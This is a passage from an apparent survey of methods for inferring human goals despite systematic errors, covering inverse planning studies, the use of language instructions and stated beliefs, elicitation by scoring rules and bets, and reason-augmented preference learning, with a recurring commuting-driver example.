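The researchers tested the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of nine possible landing sites defined a task with a known reward. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then used this inferred model of the game to work out where each player expected a command to take the craft, and chose the command that would actually take it there. This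 help significantly increased the players' rate of successful landings. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This shows that the model was useful, but not that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might similarly know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The experiment also did not infer what the players wanted. The researchers tested that step only on simulated people in a grid world, where learning the beliefs first produced accurate reward estimates and learning beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

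### Learning what a driver ignores

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use known rewards to estimate attentional biases. They assume that a driver plans with a construal, a simplified picture of the scene that includes some objects and leaves out the rest. The driver picks a construal C with probability proportional to

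exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C)).

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually collect by planning as if only the objects in C existed. |C| is the number of objects in C, which represents the mental effort of keeping track of them. The last term is the bias. In it, nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C, and λᵢ is the driver's tendency to notice that type. Someone from southern California, for example, might have a negative λ for ice. After choosing a construal, the driver plans optimally within it.

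The first test was a simple driving world with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and penalties of 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty but could make the car slide. The researchers simulated 1,000 agents, each with its own biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and generated 125 trajectories per agent across 25 scenes. They then tried to recover the biases from the trajectories, which worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. In general, biases with larger potential consequences were harder to identify.

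For example, if noticing a parked car is worth 80 points to the driver, the log-odds of noticing it are 80 − 1 + λ. The simulated biases ran from −50 to 50, so the log-odds are at least 29 and every agent notices the car. If noticing a cone is worth 8 points, the log-odds are 7 + λ, so across the same range of biases some agents always notice the cone and others never do.

This is reassuring if people behave like the model, because a bias that never affects behavior does no harm. But the model assumes that the driver weighs the true benefit of noticing an object before deciding whether to notice it, whereas real drivers sometimes miss very important things.

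Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver as one who likes driving on ice. They gave it the true reward and let it add bonuses for ice and adjust the noise and discount rate. The original agent used two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A sufficiently strange reward function could have fitted the behavior, as the greedy decomposition shows, but these fairly natural ones could not.

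In a second test, the researchers placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. About twelve minutes of driving per agent was enough to recover three biases related to how other vehicles were moving. But the agents in both tests were simulated and followed the model the researchers used to interpret them. Banerjee and colleagues say testing the method on people is an important next step.

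### Does a planner transfer?

Data on how people pursue known goals helps in learning unknown goals only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both cases. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested a simple version on seven people. The participants pursued five assigned reward functions in a grid world by steering through it with slippery controls and by choosing between pairs of ready-made paths. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the other four and used that estimate to infer the one left out. With the steering data, this worked better than setting β to 1, the common default. It made little difference with the path choices, where people were close to optimal.

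This is evidence that a planner can transfer between goals within one task. It also suggests that transfer between tasks is harder. The same people with the same goals were less reliable when steering than when choosing, so a β learned from one activity would have been wrong for the other.

In simulations, the best-fitting β stayed nearly constant across rewards for myopic people but varied more for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even a constant β didn't guarantee that the reward could be identified. When Ghosal and colleagues made the simulated people extremely myopic, many different rewards explained the behavior about equally well, because someone who looks only one step ahead will behave much the same whatever lies further away.

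Other findings count against a fixed planner. The planning budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred correlated with task difficulty as well as player skill. People also improve with practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality assumed that people's policies don't change over time. A planner estimated from someone's first week with a new car may describe them badly a few months later.

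Giving people a goal may change how they plan. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that demonstrators become more reliable about features they have been told to attend to. Likewise, a driver with a flight to catch may read a junction sign they usually ignore. If a system learned its model of the driver's planning from that trip, it would overestimate how attentive they usually are and mistake their ordinary inattention for a preference.

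The case for transfer is therefore reasonable for different goals within one familiar activity, such as different destinations on the same roads. It is much weaker for different activities, because none of these experiments used a person's biases from one activity to infer their goals in another.

### Instructions that say what matters

People can also state their goals without separate training tasks. An instruction seldom specifies a whole reward function, but it can identify which features belong in it.

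*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with spoken instructions to teach a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a person, a laptop and a table. If the person demonstrating curves the mug's path around the laptop, they might want to protect the laptop, or they might like curved paths. If they also say "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalizes the reward function if its output changes. This makes the system less likely to treat an accidental feature of the demonstration as a preference.

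The researchers tested the method on preferences drawn from a set of 242 simulated ones. On average, a method that used the instructions without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. They also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, who guided a real robot arm by hand according to 50 assigned preferences. In this experiment, masking reduced regret by 45% compared with the method without masks.

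But the method assumes people are noisily rational, so it has no model of systematic error. Suppose the driver says, "All I care about is travel time." A mask removes the river and the bakery from the reward, but the driver still takes the slow road four mornings out of five. With only travel time left in the reward, a Boltzmann model can fit these choices only by giving the driver a preference for long commutes. If we also require the reward to favor shorter trips, the best fit is β = 0, which predicts the slow road only half the time. The poor fit is a useful sign that the driver is making a systematic error or left something out of the stated goal, but it doesn't show which.

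Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine instructions with physical corrections, such as a driver turning the wheel of a semi-autonomous car while saying "Stay away from the cones!" Language models read the sentence and estimate which features it concerns, how much the weight on each should change, and how confident to be about that change. For each feature, the system updates its weight θ by

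change in θ = (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

Here Δ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the change suggested by the words, and σ² is the uncertainty about the words. Λ is how strongly the system keeps its current estimate, and it is low for features the person seems to be talking about. If Λ is 1 and σ² is 0.1, the words get ten times the weight of the correction. If σ² is 10, the correction gets ten times the weight of the words. A vague remark such as "Be careful" has a high σ², so the system relies mostly on the steering correction.

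In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, combining corrections with language gave an error of 0.08 in the learned weights, compared with 0.59 from corrections alone. The researchers also ran a pilot with 12 expert users of a robot arm and a driving study with 15 non-experts. In the driving study, the combined method had significantly lower error than either corrections or language alone. Participants also found it easier to understand than corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use. The researchers had shown them the desired behavior beforehand, so the study measured how well people could teach an assigned goal, not whether the system could discover their own goals.

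One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering toward it. From the steering correction alone, QuickLAP would have learned the wrong preference, but the words counteracted the steering. QuickLAP combined the two conflicting signals without identifying the steering as a mistake, and it would have done the same if the words had been wrong.

### When the stated goal is wrong

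A stated goal can be incomplete. A driver who says "I just want to get there quickly" probably also wants to arrive safely, and may prefer a route along the river. If the system takes the statement literally, it will count any slower choice made for safety or scenery as an error.

Hwang and colleagues tested instructions with words missing, such as "Stay away" without an object. A language model compared each demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person meant, and was right 76% of the time. This works because the speaker has one preference and the demonstration shows it. Guessing is harder when people leave out a preference because it seems too obvious to mention or because they haven't thought of it.

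A statement can also be strategic. The driver may claim to care only about time to seem practical. QuickLAP allows for uncertainty about what people mean, but it assumes its interpretation of their words is right on average. Someone who wants to make a good impression tends to misstate their goals in the same direction every time, so collecting more of their statements doesn't correct the error.

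Aspirational goals are different because the speaker may be sincere. The driver who resolves every evening to skip the bakery means it. But treating that resolution as the driver's reward function assumes that the long-run view is the right one, an assumption Bernheim questions.

A mistake about a known goal can also cause errors in later inferences. Suppose a system believes that the driver cares only about time, when they also love the river. It will model the driver as a planner who is bad at saving time. If the driver later walks to a distant café for lunch, the system may conclude that they wanted the nearest one and failed to find it.

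*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about a task's objective, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias in the learned reward. Treating a stated goal as uncertain evidence, as QuickLAP does, is usually safer than treating it as a fixed fact.

### Which departures a known goal exposes

If the goal is known and complete, any of the six departures can show up as a loss of reward, so the observer has to vary the task to tell them apart.

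| Departure | What would point to it | Evidence from these studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | One wrong picture of the world explains errors under several goals | Human players in Lunar Lander, though slow reactions might look similar |
| Inattention | The person repeatedly overlooks one type of object | Simulated drivers only, and weakest for the most consequential objects |
| Limited planning | Errors increase when the important consequences are further away | Simulated people in mazes, and models of human chess moves |
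| Temptation | The person abandons a larger reward when a smaller one is close | Simulated people only |
| Context effect | The choice changes when the same options appear in a different order | None of the studies tested this |
| Slip of execution | The action conflicts with a clear statement made at the same moment | One participant in the QuickLAP study |

Some of these errors are more likely than others to carry over to ordinary mornings, when the driver's goal is unknown. A driver who wrongly thinks the fast road is closed will probably think so whether or not there is a flight to catch. The temptation to stop at the bakery may disappear when stopping could mean missing the flight, so a driver who goes past it that morning may still give in the next day.

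## Stated beliefs

If we know what people want, we can infer what they believe from their choices, as with the Lunar Lander players. Conversely, if a driver tells us what they believe, we can learn more about what they want from their choices.

Suppose the driver thinks the fast road sometimes closes without warning. The trip takes thirty minutes when the road is open and sixty when it is closed, because the driver has to turn back. The slow road always takes forty. A driver who puts the chance of a closure at p expects the fast road to take 30 + 30p minutes on average, and so should take the slow road whenever p is above one third, if they care only about time.

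The earlier Boltzmann calculation, which gave the slow road a bonus of almost fifteen minutes, assumed that the driver expected no closures. If the driver expects a closure with probability p, the bonus is about 14.6 − 30p minutes. A driver who reports a 10% chance of closure must still be getting something worth about 11.6 minutes from the slow road. For a driver who reports 50%, the bonus is roughly zero. If the road in fact closes once a year, the second driver has a false belief and no special liking for the river.

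### Why an even split is ambiguous

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that when outcomes are uncertain, economists can't learn what people want from choices alone and should also ask people what they expect. One of his examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

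Manski imagines two kinds of proposer. The selfish one maximizes their own expected payoff, and the fair one maximizes the expected product of the two payoffs. Each may hold any of three expectations about responders. Their best offers when dividing $10 are as follows.

| What the proposer expects of responders | Chance that they accept c dollars | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
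| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easygoing | 1/2 + c/10, reaching 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Satisfied with half | c/(10 − c), reaching 100% at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Demanding | c/10, reaching 100% only at $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, including two of the three selfish ones. An observer who sees only a $5 offer can't tell whether the proposer is being generous or is afraid of a refusal.

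Suppose the proposer also reports how demanding they expect responders to be. If they expect easygoing responders, a $5 offer shows that they are fair, because a selfish proposer would have offered $2.50. If they expect demanding responders, the same $5 offer shows that they are selfish, because a fair proposer would have offered $6.67.

The proposer's stated belief doesn't help distinguish a selfish proposer from a fair one if the proposer expects responders to be satisfied with half. A selfish proposer who offers c then expects to earn (10 − c) × c/(10 − c) = c, so they gain by raising the offer until it reaches $5. The fair proposer's expected value is c², which also rises until $5. Above $5, acceptance is certain, so both lose by offering more. We could separate them by removing the responder's right to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game. The selfish proposer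 would then give nothing, and the fair one would still give $5.

All of this assumes that proposers choose the best offer given their beliefs. A selfish proposer who expects responders to accept low offers but is bad at arithmetic might also offer $5, and the belief report would then make them look fair.

*Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) applies Manski's proposal to a broad sample of the Dutch population. It analyzes 377 proposers, each of whom chose one of eight ways to divide €10 and then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each division. The average estimates differed substantially from responders' actual acceptance rates.

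The researchers fitted one model with the stated beliefs and another that assumed every proposer knew the true acceptance rates. They used both to predict gifts in a dictator game, which neither model had been fitted to. The model with true acceptance rates predicted that 67% of people would give nothing and almost nobody would give €4.50, which was actually the most common gift. The model with stated beliefs correctly predicted the general shape of the distribution of gifts. Assuming that proposers had correct beliefs had made people look much more selfish than they were.

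The model with stated beliefs also suggested that people made similar offers for different reasons. In simulations of men without jobs, young and highly educated men made nearly even offers because they expected people to refuse such offers less often, while older, less educated men made them because they disliked unequal outcomes.

### Asking for a probability

Surveys have often asked whether an event is "very likely" or "not too likely", but people use such phrases differently. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (Manski, 2017) describes the format that most economists now use, which asks for the percent chance that something will happen. For a quantity such as travel time, the interviewer asks for the chance that it will be below each of several thresholds, such as thirty-five and forty-five minutes. Most people are willing to answer, and their answers are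 usually consistent with each other when the questions concern well-defined events in their own lives.

An accurate statement of belief can mean one that matches the world or one that matches what the person believes. An observer looking for mistakes needs the second kind of accuracy, because they want to find false beliefs that people report honestly, but it is much harder to check. In a 1994 survey, men estimated on average that they had a 16% chance of being burgled in the coming year, although only 5% of them had been burgled in the previous year. They may have believed burglary was that common, or dread may have raised the number they gave.

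If dread raised the number, the answer reflects a preference as well as a belief. Manski considers this possibility for stated risks of burglary and for teenagers, who greatly overstate their chance of dying soon. He finds the evidence unclear, because people don't overstate their chance of losing a job in the same way. A driver who hates being stuck in traffic might likewise say "50%" partly to express how bad a closure would be, and the observer would then mistake a strong dislike of delay for a false belief about roads.

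The wording of a question also affects the beliefs people report. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer and others how many would refuse it. The answers generally implied lower acceptance rates when the question was about accepting. They assumed that the belief behind a proposer's choice lay midway between the beliefs reported under the two wordings. This assumption is an observation model, and the reports alone could not have shown that the midpoint was right. They also found that proposers who were optimistic about acceptance tended to mind less about getting less than the other player. A model that treated beliefs and preferences as unrelated would have attributed some of the effect of one to the other.

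People also round, so most answers are multiples of five or ten, and "50%" sometimes means that the person has no idea. Manski and a colleague asked 552 people for their chance of living to 75 and then asked whether the answer was exact. About half said they had rounded or approximated, and 248 had a range in mind, which averaged 17.6 percentage points wide. In the driver's case, a range that wide would leave the value of the slow road uncertain by about five minutes. Interviewers can reduce false precision by letting people answer with a range.

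### Paying for honest answers

Surveys seldom reward accurate answers, because somebody would have to check later what happened. Laboratory experiments often do. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* introduced a method in which a person wins a fixed prize if their prediction error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. Suppose the error is squared, the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the smaller prize is nothing. Someone who believes an event has probability p and reports q then wins with probability

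1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The chance of winning is highest when q equals p, so the person does best by reporting their belief honestly. Their attitude to risk makes no difference, because only the chance of winning varies, not the size of the prize.

However, a small lie carries little penalty. A driver who believes the chance of a closure is 10% but reports 25% lowers their chance of winning from 91% to about 89%. That lie would reduce the inferred bonus for the slow road from 11.6 minutes to 7.1.

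*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that explaining the incentives made people less truthful and their false reports leaned toward the middle of the scale. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave participants a known probability to report, so any departure from it was an error. With the incentives fully explained, more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants told the truth most often when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the payment. For a driver with no reason to mislead anyone, a plain question is probably at least as good as a payment scheme they may misunderstand.

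### Bets that reveal beliefs

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, and bets let them infer beliefs from choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a procedure that can recover an exact probability. The person names a cutoff q for some event, and a computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1.

- If r is below q, the person wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the event happens, and nothing otherwise.
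- If r is q or more, the person wins $1 with probability r if the event does not happen, and nothing otherwise.

Someone who thinks the event has probability p expects to win with probability p(1 − r) when betting on it and (1 − p)r when betting against it. Betting on it is better exactly when r is below p, so the best cutoff to name is p.

Suppose a woman states a probability of 0.5 for tails before a coin has been flipped, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails in a row. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of one result makes the other more likely. She could instead like betting on change, but they regard that as a very strange preference.

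Which explanation is right affects what else we can learn about her. After six heads, she would rather receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the other way around. After six tails, she prefers the reverse. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she is assigning blueberries to the outcome she thinks more likely, so we can infer that she likes them better. If she just enjoys betting on change, her choices don't reveal which berry she prefers.

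Köszegi and Rabin suggest the same test for small investors who lose money by trading too often. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly expect the stocks they buy to outperform other stocks. If they also bet that those stocks will do better, the false belief becomes the more plausible explanation.

Using bets to measure beliefs also requires assumptions. The person must prefer a higher chance of winning money to a lower one, and a dollar must be worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. An investor whose savings are in the stock market violates the second condition. A dollar would be worth more to them after a market fall, when they would be poorer, so they may bet on a fall even if they think it is unlikely.

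These are normative assumptions, since someone with a taste for betting on change could place the same bets. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary economics needs such assumptions too. A person who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if somebody imposed the death without offering a choice. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, but no choice could rule it out. So bets avoid some problems of speech, such as vague wording, but the impossibility theorem still applies to them.

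### Beliefs in models of sequential choice

Most models of sequential choice use neither reported beliefs nor bets. Rawat and Rust count that, with S states and A actions, such models have to infer 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknowns from a policy that contains S(A − 1) independent probabilities. The unknowns are the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about where each action leads. With 10 states and two actions, 10 observed probabilities would have to determine 211 unknowns, of which 200 are beliefs.

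The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which learn directly from recorded transitions without an explicit model of the world, implicitly make the same assumption. Trained on trip records, such a method would treat the driver as knowing that the fast road almost never closes, and would therefore explain their fear of closures as a liking for the slow road.

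Manski finds rational expectations implausible in many settings, because ordinary people face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. For example, labor economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it is odd to assume teenagers know. A wrong assumption about expectations can also distort the inferred preferences. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

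Some models allow for false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work in cognitive science that treats people as planners acting on beliefs that may be wrong, and infers those beliefs together with their goals. This is harder at scale. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates beliefs from behavior, then infers rewards given those beliefs, and leaves joint inference to future work. Stated beliefs could help here, but nobody could ask a person for all 200 probabilities even in the small example, so the questions would have to focus on the few that affect the choice.

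### When the observer is missing information

A stated belief may be true even if it conflicts with the observer's records. For example, a driver may have heard on the radio about a road closure that never reached the navigation company's database. The observer would then mistake a sensible choice for an error.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though every decision was right.

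One method measures how much missing information it would take to make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. It first fits one reward function to all the records and freezes it. It then adjusts the reward separately for each patient's record, making the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining decisions. Large adjustments suggest that the decision-makers may have known a lot that the records leave out.

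In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact controlled a single decision and 1.1 when it controlled two. It rose to 2.7 when two hidden facts each controlled a different decision. So the adjustment increased with the amount of missing information and not just the number of affected choices.

The researchers also studied how intensive care doctors treated low blood pressure. When the model used only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding measurements that did little to predict treatment lowered it only to 13.56, but adding all the recorded measurements lowered it to 5.63. With all the measurements included, the adjustments raised the share of decisions the model matched from 63% to 89%. That rise is weaker evidence, because a model that can adjust the reward for each patient will naturally fit better.

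The method can't show that the doctors were right, because it assumes they were close to optimal. If some doctors made systematic mistakes with certain patients, the adjustments would grow in the same way. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether we trust the records or the doctors. Asking doctors what they expected from each treatment and what they had seen at the bedside could provide some of the missing evidence.

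### What accurate beliefs leave open

Suppose the driver reports a 1% chance that the fast road is closed, knows that it takes thirty minutes and the slow road forty, and still takes the slow road. The report makes a false belief about the roads unlikely. But the driver might love the river, give in to temptation at the bakery, or compare only the first few turns. If all three kinds of driver would have given the same report, it doesn't change the relative likelihood of these explanations.

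Beliefs are only one input to planning. The observer learns from a stated belief what the driver expected from each road, but not how far ahead the driver looked or whether they followed their plan. The observer could test the false belief again by giving the driver correct information and watching whether they switch roads, but a driver who plans badly might not switch even with correct information.

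Temptation can involve a false belief about one's own future behavior. Köszegi and Rabin propose asking people to bet on what they will choose later, by attaching a small payment to one of the options. Someone might bet that they will exercise and say that they would commit to it if they could, but then always watch television. This person overestimates their self-control.

Such bets work only if the payment is too small to change the choice and the person would rather attach it to an option they will choose than to one they won't. The bets are also ambiguous when the person's behavior is unpredictable. Someone who watches television three times out of four may still bet on exercise, knowing they will probably lose, because the bet gives them an extra reason to exercise. Köszegi and Rabin found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

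Even when people clearly mispredict their own behavior, the error doesn't show whether to respect the predicted choice or the actual one. In one example, a pregnant woman would choose to give birth without anesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labor. The later choice serves her better if she had failed to imagine the pain, but the earlier one does if she lacked the self-control to carry out what she wanted. Likewise, a driver who bets every evening on skipping the bakery and stops there every morning is wrong about their own behavior, but the lost bets don't show whether stopping is a mistake.

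## Verbal explanations

Suppose a driver knows the travel times of both roads but still takes the slow one. If a passenger asks why, the driver might give a reason after the choice, such as "For the river." The driver could also think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while still deciding: "The fast road goes away from town, that can't be right, so left here."

When the driver explains a choice afterward, they name something they think led to it, so the explanation is mostly evidence about the reward function. Thinking aloud shows what the driver considered before choosing, which here was only a comparison of the first turns, so it is mostly evidence about the planner.

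The impossibility theorem still applies to both stated reasons and thinking aloud. To learn from stated reasons, an observer has to assume that people know what motivated them and will say so. Thinking aloud requires less self-knowledge, but the observer still has to assume that people can voice their thoughts as they have them without changing them.

### How a reason separates causes from coincidences

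The slow road has both a river and a bakery, so every trip along it is as much evidence that the person likes the river as that they like the bakery. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that must learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the robot sees, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one.

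Suppose the reward is a weight for being large plus a weight for being red, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. The comparisons reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 3, the possibilities include these:

| Weight on size | Weight on color | Chance of choosing large red over small blue | Chance of choosing large blue over small red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
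| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would show whether the person's preference is based on size or color. The explanation "because it is larger" would also show this if the robot assumes that the stated reason accounts for the whole preference, since the weight on color must then be zero.

Real robots don't have a ready-made list of features such as size and color, so the researchers' method, ReCouPLe, works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a neural network turns each course of robot behavior into a vector φ of the same length. The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

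φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

The reward is the dot product of φ with a vector for the task description, so it splits into two parts as well. Training adjusts the network until the reason part alone predicts the person's preference. A strict version also penalizes any difference in the remainder between the two options, while a looser version requires only that the reason part differ more than the remainder.

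The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two cubes, where the right choice was always the larger one. In each task, the larger cube was always the same color during training. They then swapped the colors and measured how often the learned reward still favored the larger cube. The table shows the results for a picking task and a placing task.

| Method | Picking | Placing |
| --- | --- | --- |
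| Choices only, each task learned separately | 54% | 83% |
| Choices only, both tasks learned together | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons added as an extra training target | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82% | 94% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63% | 81% |

With the original colors, every method scored at least 94%. Adding the reasons as an extra target barely helped, because the system could still use color. The strict version prevented this, and still reached 78% on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But when the system learned four tasks together, the strict version scored 86% on a pulling task, against 91% for choices alone.

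In a second set of tasks, the preferences depended on several features, such as a firm grasp and avoiding a wall. The system trained on 6,000 comparisons from three tasks and then judged behavior in a fourth. Accuracy rose from 55% with choices alone to 66% with the strict version.

No human gave any of these reasons. In the first set of tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In the second, the researchers drew each reason at random, with

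P(reason j) ∝ exp(how much feature j favored the chosen option).

This formula is an observation model for honest explanations. Suppose the slow road gains 3 units of reward from the river and 2 from the bakery, and loses 2 from the extra time. A driver who follows the formula would name the river 73% of the time and the bakery 27%. A driver who is embarrassed about the bakery would name the river every time, and a system trained on those reasons would give the bakery no credit.

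Honest reasons can mislead a system too. If the driver says they stopped for pastry, ReCouPLe will learn a reward for pastry. Pastry did cause the choice, but the driver may have been admitting a mistake.

### Indifference or inattention

People also leave things out of their demonstrations, and a robot can ask about the gaps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* considers a person who guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to show that they do.

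The paper gives each feature its own reliability parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here τ is the path of the arm, φᵢ is the value of feature i along it, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how closely they attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behavior. If it is zero for the laptop, we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person didn't care about the laptop or didn't attend to it.

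The robot first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares the variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either pursued or ignored each feature. A language model rules out features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives more demonstrations with that in mind. When the system learns the reward, it assigns a high β to the laptop in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

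Twelve people each gave demonstrations with a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform its current plan, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021 on average. The other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

These gains are small, and they depend on how the system interpreted the demonstrations. Without the adjusted β values, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. With the adjusted values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Asking therefore helped mainly by indicating which feature the person had been attending to. Participants' accounts support that assumption, since nearly all said they had emphasized the named feature. After only watching the robot, they often misjudged which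 feature was the problem. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

The study covered only half of the original ambiguity because the researchers had told participants to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The paper suggests that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all. The answer would be a stated preference, only as accurate as the person's self-knowledge.

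### Choosing from a list of possible reasons

Many differences between options never strike people as reasons to choose one. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably didn't choose it because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model lacks the background knowledge to rule that out. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses language models to supply that knowledge.

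One method asks a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs. It condenses these reasons into a short list of dimensions, which for movies include emotional depth, action and humor. Each option is also described by 4,096 numbers. A language model compares options along each dimension, and the method uses those comparisons to find the matching direction in the space of these numbers. To learn someone's preferences, it then fits only ten weights instead of 4,096.

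Two preregistered experiments tested this, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices. Some only made the choices, while others also saw what the system would infer from each one, such as that they love emotional films, and could correct the inference. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy at predicting choices the model hadn't seen.

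| What participants did | Comparison model | Dilemmas | Movies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only chose | Ten random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Chose, then kept or removed each inference | The same list without the feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Chose, then re-rated each inference on a five-level scale | The same list without the feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The list of reasons helped more than the feedback did. The feedback was most useful when the system had data on only a few choices.

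The −0.7 is odd. Having participants keep or remove inferences about movies didn't improve predictions, yet they clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that used this feedback, by about one point on a six-point scale. Perhaps people accept any flattering, plausible description of themselves. Or perhaps the summaries described what they wanted, and their choices fell short of it, as when someone might value thoughtful films but keep picking action films. Accuracy on further choices can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only how well a model predicts what people choose.

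The list also rests on the assumption that people are influenced only by things that sound like reasons. If the order of routes on the screen sways the driver, no item on the list covers this, so the model would treat the effect as noise or attribute it to whatever feature the top route usually has.

### Thinking aloud at scale

Thinking aloud was a standard method in the early years of cognitive science, but researchers had to transcribe and code every recording by hand, so most studies had only a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the steps the player had considered,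 including dead ends.

Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other more than any language model agreed with them, but the best models came close. Hand-coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken about 816 hours, while the chosen model coded them in under two hours for $74.

The goal of the game is known, so the graphs can show how people fail. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division and 59% of the others. Of the players who got the division problems wrong, 47% never tried dividing. A wrong answer alone would not have shown whether a player had tried division and made a mistake or hadn't thought of it.

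Silence is weaker evidence than speech, since a player may have considered division without mentioning it. The software prompted quiet players to keep talking, but the researchers still discarded 1,240 of the original 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant.

Thinking aloud could also change how people think. Players who did so took about seven seconds longer per problem than a silent control group and solved 49% of the problems instead of 53%, a difference that fell just short of significance. The same problems were hard for both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior. Thinking aloud seems to slow people down without changing their approach much.

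### From transcripts to models of the process

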